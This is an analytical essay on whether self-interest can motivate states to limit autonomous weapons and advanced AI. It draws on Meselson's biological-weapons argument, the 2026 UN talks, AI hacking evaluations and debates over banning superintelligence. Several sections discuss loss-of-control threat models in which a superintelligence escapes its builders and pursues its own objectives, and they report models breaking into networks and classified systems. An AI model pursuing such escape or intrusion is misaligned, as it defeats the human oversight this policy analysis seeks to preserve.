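Tegmark told Meselson that some people call a ban stupid because nobody can think of a good way to verify it, and asked whether critics could have said the same of the Biological Weapons Convention. Meselson replied that most people who think verification can't work have misunderstood its purpose. He said a treaty needs a continuing search, through intelligence services and informers, and a heavy penalty if they find even one prohibited object. Nobody expects the search to find every missile in Russia, he said. He credited the idea to specialists in nuclear treaties.

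If a state hides 100 missiles, and the other side has an independent 2 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If the state hides only five, the chance is about 10 percent. Imperfect detection can therefore deter a state from hiding a large arsenal, if the penalty is heavy enough to outweigh what the state hopes to gain. Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent on penalties, since the Soviet programme continued after the United States accused Moscow of a violation.

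Software also makes a treaty hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human to approve its target can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Inspectors might count every drone in a country and still not know whether any of them broke the treaty. They would need to examine and test the code, which governments guard. When the UN's expert group on these weapons finished its report in September 2026, Turkey said, according to a UN transcript, that it would accept the text on the understanding that it did not oblige states to share source code or training data. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) likens checking compliance to "tilting at windmills", because states mostly review their own weapons and disclose very little. A treaty could limit things that inspectors can see, such as the number of armed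 drones, but that would also restrict the piloted drones on which armies already rely.

Tegmark suggested that a stigma against autonomous weapons might be powerful even without perfect verification. He compared it to the stigma against biological weapons, saying that anyone at MIT who tried to start making them in secret would struggle to persuade a single biology student to help. Meselson agreed that this made "perfect sense".

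Stigma makes cheating harder and riskier, since a secret programme needs willing staff and any of them might talk. But the Soviet Union found tens of thousands of people to work on germ weapons after it signed the treaty against them. Stigma also attaches more easily to a weapon that people can recognise. An engineer who writes software to help a drone follow a moving vehicle may not think of it as work on an autonomous weapon.

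### The United Nations talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution urging the Geneva group to finish drafting the elements of an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on that draft.

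The expert group adopted its report on 4 September. A *Washington Post* investigation, relayed by Tan Jingjing (2026) of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed from the text on the last day of the talks. These included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that humans review targets identified by AI before a strike. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

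In November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from a group that favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding.

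The United States argues that existing law requires human judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards would put its forces at a disadvantage against adversaries who ignore them. In March it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Russia also considers existing law sufficient, and regards how a state controls its weapons as a sovereign matter. It says autonomous weapons can be more precise than human soldiers and do not tire, but its drone attacks on Ukrainians who are civilians undercut the suggestion that better technology will protect civilians.

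China says it supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe". But China would prohibit only weapons that meet five criteria at once: they are lethal, allow no human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve beyond human control. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little. China also urged all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and protect strategic stability, in a statement quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This appeal to security concerns the balance among great powers, whereas Meselson worried about cheap weapons in the hands of weak states.

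If Meselson's argument applied fully to autonomous weapons, the leading military powers would have the most to gain from a ban. But in Geneva, the pressure for one came mainly from countries with much smaller armed forces. The leading powers may have misjudged their interests, as Meselson believed the United States had when it built up its germ weapons. But they would also be reluctant to support a ban if they valued the weapons highly and doubted that their own restraint would change what others do.

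Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. That would free them from the Russian and American vetoes, but both countries could stay out. Such a treaty might still strengthen the stigma against the weapons, but it would not restrain the states best able to develop them and show others how to use them, and Meselson's argument depends on those states' restraint.

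## Self-interested arguments for limiting advanced AI

People who want governments to limit advanced AI appeal to self-interest in two ways. The non-proliferation argument is that dangerous capabilities will become cheap and arm criminals, terrorists and weaker states. The loss-of-control argument is that superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could escape its builders' control, so no state would gain by building it.

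Campaigners often make both arguments at once. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) starts with the hacking abilities of an AI model called Mythos, then says superintelligence is a much worse problem, and later warns that terrorists may one day be able to build it. But the arguments lead to different policies. A government worried about cheap hacking tools can keep its own and try to deny them to others, while one that expects to lose control of superintelligence has to stop its own companies from building it.

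### Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for non-proliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI will let small groups carry out attacks that only states could manage before. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. They think a similar group using AI could do far more damage. They also expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, because cures take a long time to develop and the operators of power grids and water systems can leave software out of date for years.

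Under their plan, governments would treat the chips needed to train and run AI models "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, officials would inspect data centres, and chips could switch themselves off if moved to an unauthorised country. Developers would also have to protect their models' trained parameters from theft and stop users from getting dangerous help.

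This resembles Meselson's reasoning, but Hendrycks and colleagues mention neither Meselson nor Nixon when they argue for controlling chips or reject a moratorium on AI development. Most of their precedents are nuclear. They cite biological weapons mainly as something the great powers have kept from terrorists, which is a precedent for denying a weapon to others rather than giving it up. Meselson feared governments that had no other strategic weapon, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fear terrorists, whom the United States and China both have reason to keep weak.

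### How cheap the capabilities are

Evidence from late 2026 supports the claim about low cost, at least for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April it reported that a model had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

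In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) gives a median attack cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so an attack on a real company would probably be harder.

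These are the costs of running a model that OpenAI had already spent a great deal to develop. Meselson similarly said that germ weapons would be cheap only "once developed". Criminals could not afford to develop GPT-6.2 Astra, but they may be able to wait until someone releases a similar model for free. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse and refuse requests, but it cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

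Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October. If the gap stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by about June 2027.

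Open-weight models can already do some damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren infers in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that the agencies no longer think they can keep these capabilities out of malicious hands, and agrees.

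Meselson gave no figures for the cost of a germ weapon, so the claim that the weapon is cheap has better support for AI than it had for germ weapons in 1969. The claim that cheap weapons favour the weak has less support, because rich countries can buy the same tools and run many more copies of them, and defenders can prepare during the months before open-weight models catch up with the leading ones.

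The comparison between chips and uranium is also weak in one respect. Every new atomic bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it for free. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. Controls on chips can therefore limit who trains the most capable models and how many copies they run, but they cannot take back a released model.

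### Copying the leader

Closed models also help competitors through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say distillation greatly shortens development and cuts costs. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company took from American models.

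China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, but it also defended distillation as common practice and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to an article in the state newspaper *Global Times* (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry's defence of distillation makes it more plausible that some took place, but not that it was as central to Chinese AI as the agencies say.

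If the agencies are even partly right, AI fits Meselson's observation that inventing a weapon takes far more effort than reproducing one. The leading country's work makes AI cheaper to develop for everyone behind it, even when the leader is only selling a product. This seems to strengthen the case for American restraint, but the agencies do not draw that conclusion. They advise AI companies to detect distillers, subtly alter the answers distillers get, and share information about them. They describe distillation as a threat to American "technological leadership", which they want to preserve.

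### Why the leader would rather control AI than give it up

In 1969 the United States could give up cheap biological weapons and keep its advantage in expensive nuclear ones. With AI, the advantage and the cheap substitute come from the same technology. An open-weight model that criminals download in 2027 may roughly match what the leading companies sold in 2026. If the United States stopped building better models, it would slow the supply of cheap imitations but also give up the source of its advantage.

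In the break-even condition, the United States would give up all of *V*, the very large value of advanced AI to its owner, if it renounced the technology. Export controls and better security would cost much less, mainly their own expense and some lost sales. A government could therefore accept everything Meselson said about cheap weapons and still choose controls. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend controls, along with adopting AI-enabled weapons and building chip factories at home. They think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want "precisely these hazardous capabilities".

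A country can also build a model without releasing it widely. Miotti describes how Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April because of its hacking abilities. Withholding a model costs the developer sales, but it keeps the model away from criminals and gives distillers less to copy. It does not protect anyone if the developer cannot control the model.

### When the builder could lose control

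If superintelligence would probably escape its builder's control, *V* is negative, and the leading state has a reason not to build it whether or not poor countries or terrorists would have copied it. This loss-of-control argument reaches Meselson's conclusion, that the leader should give something up, without relying on his premise about low cost. A powerful rival still matters, because it could lose control of a superintelligence too.

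Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a superintelligent system could pursue its own objectives and so, unlike a nuclear weapon, would not be a tool. He thinks that research on controlling AI is falling far behind AI's growing abilities, and that developers do not understand how their own systems work. He concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building superintelligence. He wants the United States to ban it at home and then negotiate an international ban, with sanctions and export controls against countries that stay out.

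In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any government that understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them, because its leaders do not want to die. If a government remained unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on an alliance of major powers prepared to use military force.

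Max Tegmark made a version of the self-interested argument aimed at Washington in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025. He said people confuse two races with China. One is a race for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools it can control. The other is a "suicide race" to release superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. On this view, a government can compete as hard as it likes for dominance and still refuse to enter the suicide race.

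None of these arguments relies on the 1969 decision. Miotti's precedent is nuclear arms control. Yudkowsky and Soares say that treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons offer some precedent for verification, although the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Tegmark discussed Meselson's argument with him in 2019 in connection with autonomous weapons, but did not mention it when explaining why China and the United States would both hold back from superintelligence. These arguments resemble Meselson's in appealing to a state's own interest, but there is little sign that he influenced them directly.

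### What a ban would cost

The benefits of advanced AI give governments a strong reason to reject this argument. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate and a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it, and that any definition would probably cover useful systems too. He expected that by about 2030 an AI system might have largely solved mathematics and sped up much of science without threatening anyone's control. A ban written a few years earlier might have forbidden that system.

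Tegmark answered that the law would not need a definition. Companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system was safe enough, as drug companies do with the US Food and Drug Administration, and a company that couldn't show it could control its system would not get permission. Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators set standards for a plane's parts and for how its makers manage risk, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Tegmark accepted this and said that a company could make a quantitative case instead.

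Ball also worried that a ban would leave superintelligence research to a specially approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, because he said nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. He thought that giving a small group that much control might itself be dangerous. Tegmark's distinction between tools and superintelligence does not fully answer this concern, because somebody has to decide when a tool has become too capable. Two countries racing to build the best tools would also have a strong incentive to get as close to that limit as they could.

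### How much risk a government would accept

Estimates of the risk differ widely. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if governments do not regulate AI. Ball put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent or less, but later said he had made up the number on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a controlled superintelligence would be worth *B* to the state that builds it, that losing control would cost that state *L*, and that control fails with probability *q*. If no other country would build one, building pays when

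(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *L*.

If *L* were, hypothetically, 99 times *B*, building would be worthwhile only if *q* were below 1 percent. A government would therefore build if it believed Ball but not if it believed Tegmark.

A rival changes the calculation. Let *r* be the chance that a rival builds superintelligence if the first state holds back, and *D* the harm that the rival would do with it if it kept control. Assume also that the rival would run the same risk of losing control, and that whichever state builds first is the only one to build. Building then pays when

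(1 − *q*) × (*B* + *r* × *D*) > *q* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

With *D* equal to *B*, the highest acceptable risk rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent if there is a 50 percent chance that the rival builds, and to about 16 percent if there is a 90 percent chance. It rises because holding back protects the state less when the rival may lose control instead, not because the state has become more reckless.

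Hendrycks and colleagues fear this outcome. They think a country that lets AI systems improve themselves at full speed is "highly likely" to lose control of them, but that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a risk of 10 percent or more. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

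Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they reply that these are not the real odds. In the calculation above, a government that accepted Tegmark's 90 percent would hold back unless it was almost certain its rival would build. The loss-of-control argument therefore gives leaders a very strong reason to hold back if they believe the risk is high, but little reason if they don't. Meselson had an easier task because many soldiers already thought germ weapons were nearly useless.

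### Whether China would hold back

Ball doubted that countries would cooperate on a ban. He said he was not sure what losing the AI race to China would mean, and he did not think it was the worst possible outcome, but he thought Chinese technological dominance would be bad.

Tegmark replied that the Chinese Communist Party likes control too much to let a company build something that could overthrow it. He repeated Elon Musk's account of telling senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. Musk said they looked dismayed, and within about a month China introduced its first AI regulations. The story is second-hand, and the timing does not show that the warning caused the rules. The general point is more persuasive, since a ruling party has a strong interest in not being replaced. But Chinese leaders would have to believe that the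 danger was real and close, and they might still doubt that Washington would stop.

The September advisory gives advocates of restraint a better reply than they seem to have noticed. The agencies say distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. If so, an American halt would make it harder for these companies to race ahead, because they would have no newer American models to copy. Then *r* would depend partly on what the United States did, much as Meselson thought the spread of germ weapons depended on the great powers. But the companies also have skilled researchers, so an American halt might only delay them.

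### Checking that others comply

Hendrycks and colleagues object that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. Miotti thinks inspectors could detect violations. Almost all of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one Dutch company. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. A project of that size would be harder to hide than the Soviet germ programme was.

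*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers its own objection. To keep chips from smugglers, it proposes tamper-evident cameras in data centres and says that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. The same measures would help to check compliance with a moratorium. They would not show what a declared data centre was doing, but Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine its code without revealing secrets.

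However, they do not expect states to rely on promises. They think a country racing towards superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage its project, first by hacking and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres, and that this threat already discourages such a race. This argument also appeals to self-interest, but it relies on fear of retaliation, and a war could start if one side misjudged the other.

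Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could remove the physical evidence and make monitoring impossible within a few years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on the computing power used for training would not stop progress, because developers would still find better methods and data. He also argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Governments would probably tolerate inspectors in their data centres if they saw advanced AI the same way, so verification also depends on belief in the risk.

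### American policy in 2026

The American government acted mainly to control who could use dangerous capabilities. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Trump administration then set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. In June it used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a scaled-back version called Fable 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. These measures follow the non-proliferation argument because they restrict access to the models but leave companies free to build better ones.

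President Trump was willing to consider limits on AI as long as the United States kept its lead over China. In early November, Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

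The proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, come closer to the loss-of-control argument. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. It also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and Anthropic would keep developing AI under these rules.

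A short wait is easier to reconcile with rivalry than a ban is. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept working, a single wait could shorten that lead by two or three months, and three or four waits could eliminate it. The lead would shrink less if Chinese companies depend on copying American models as heavily as the security agencies say.
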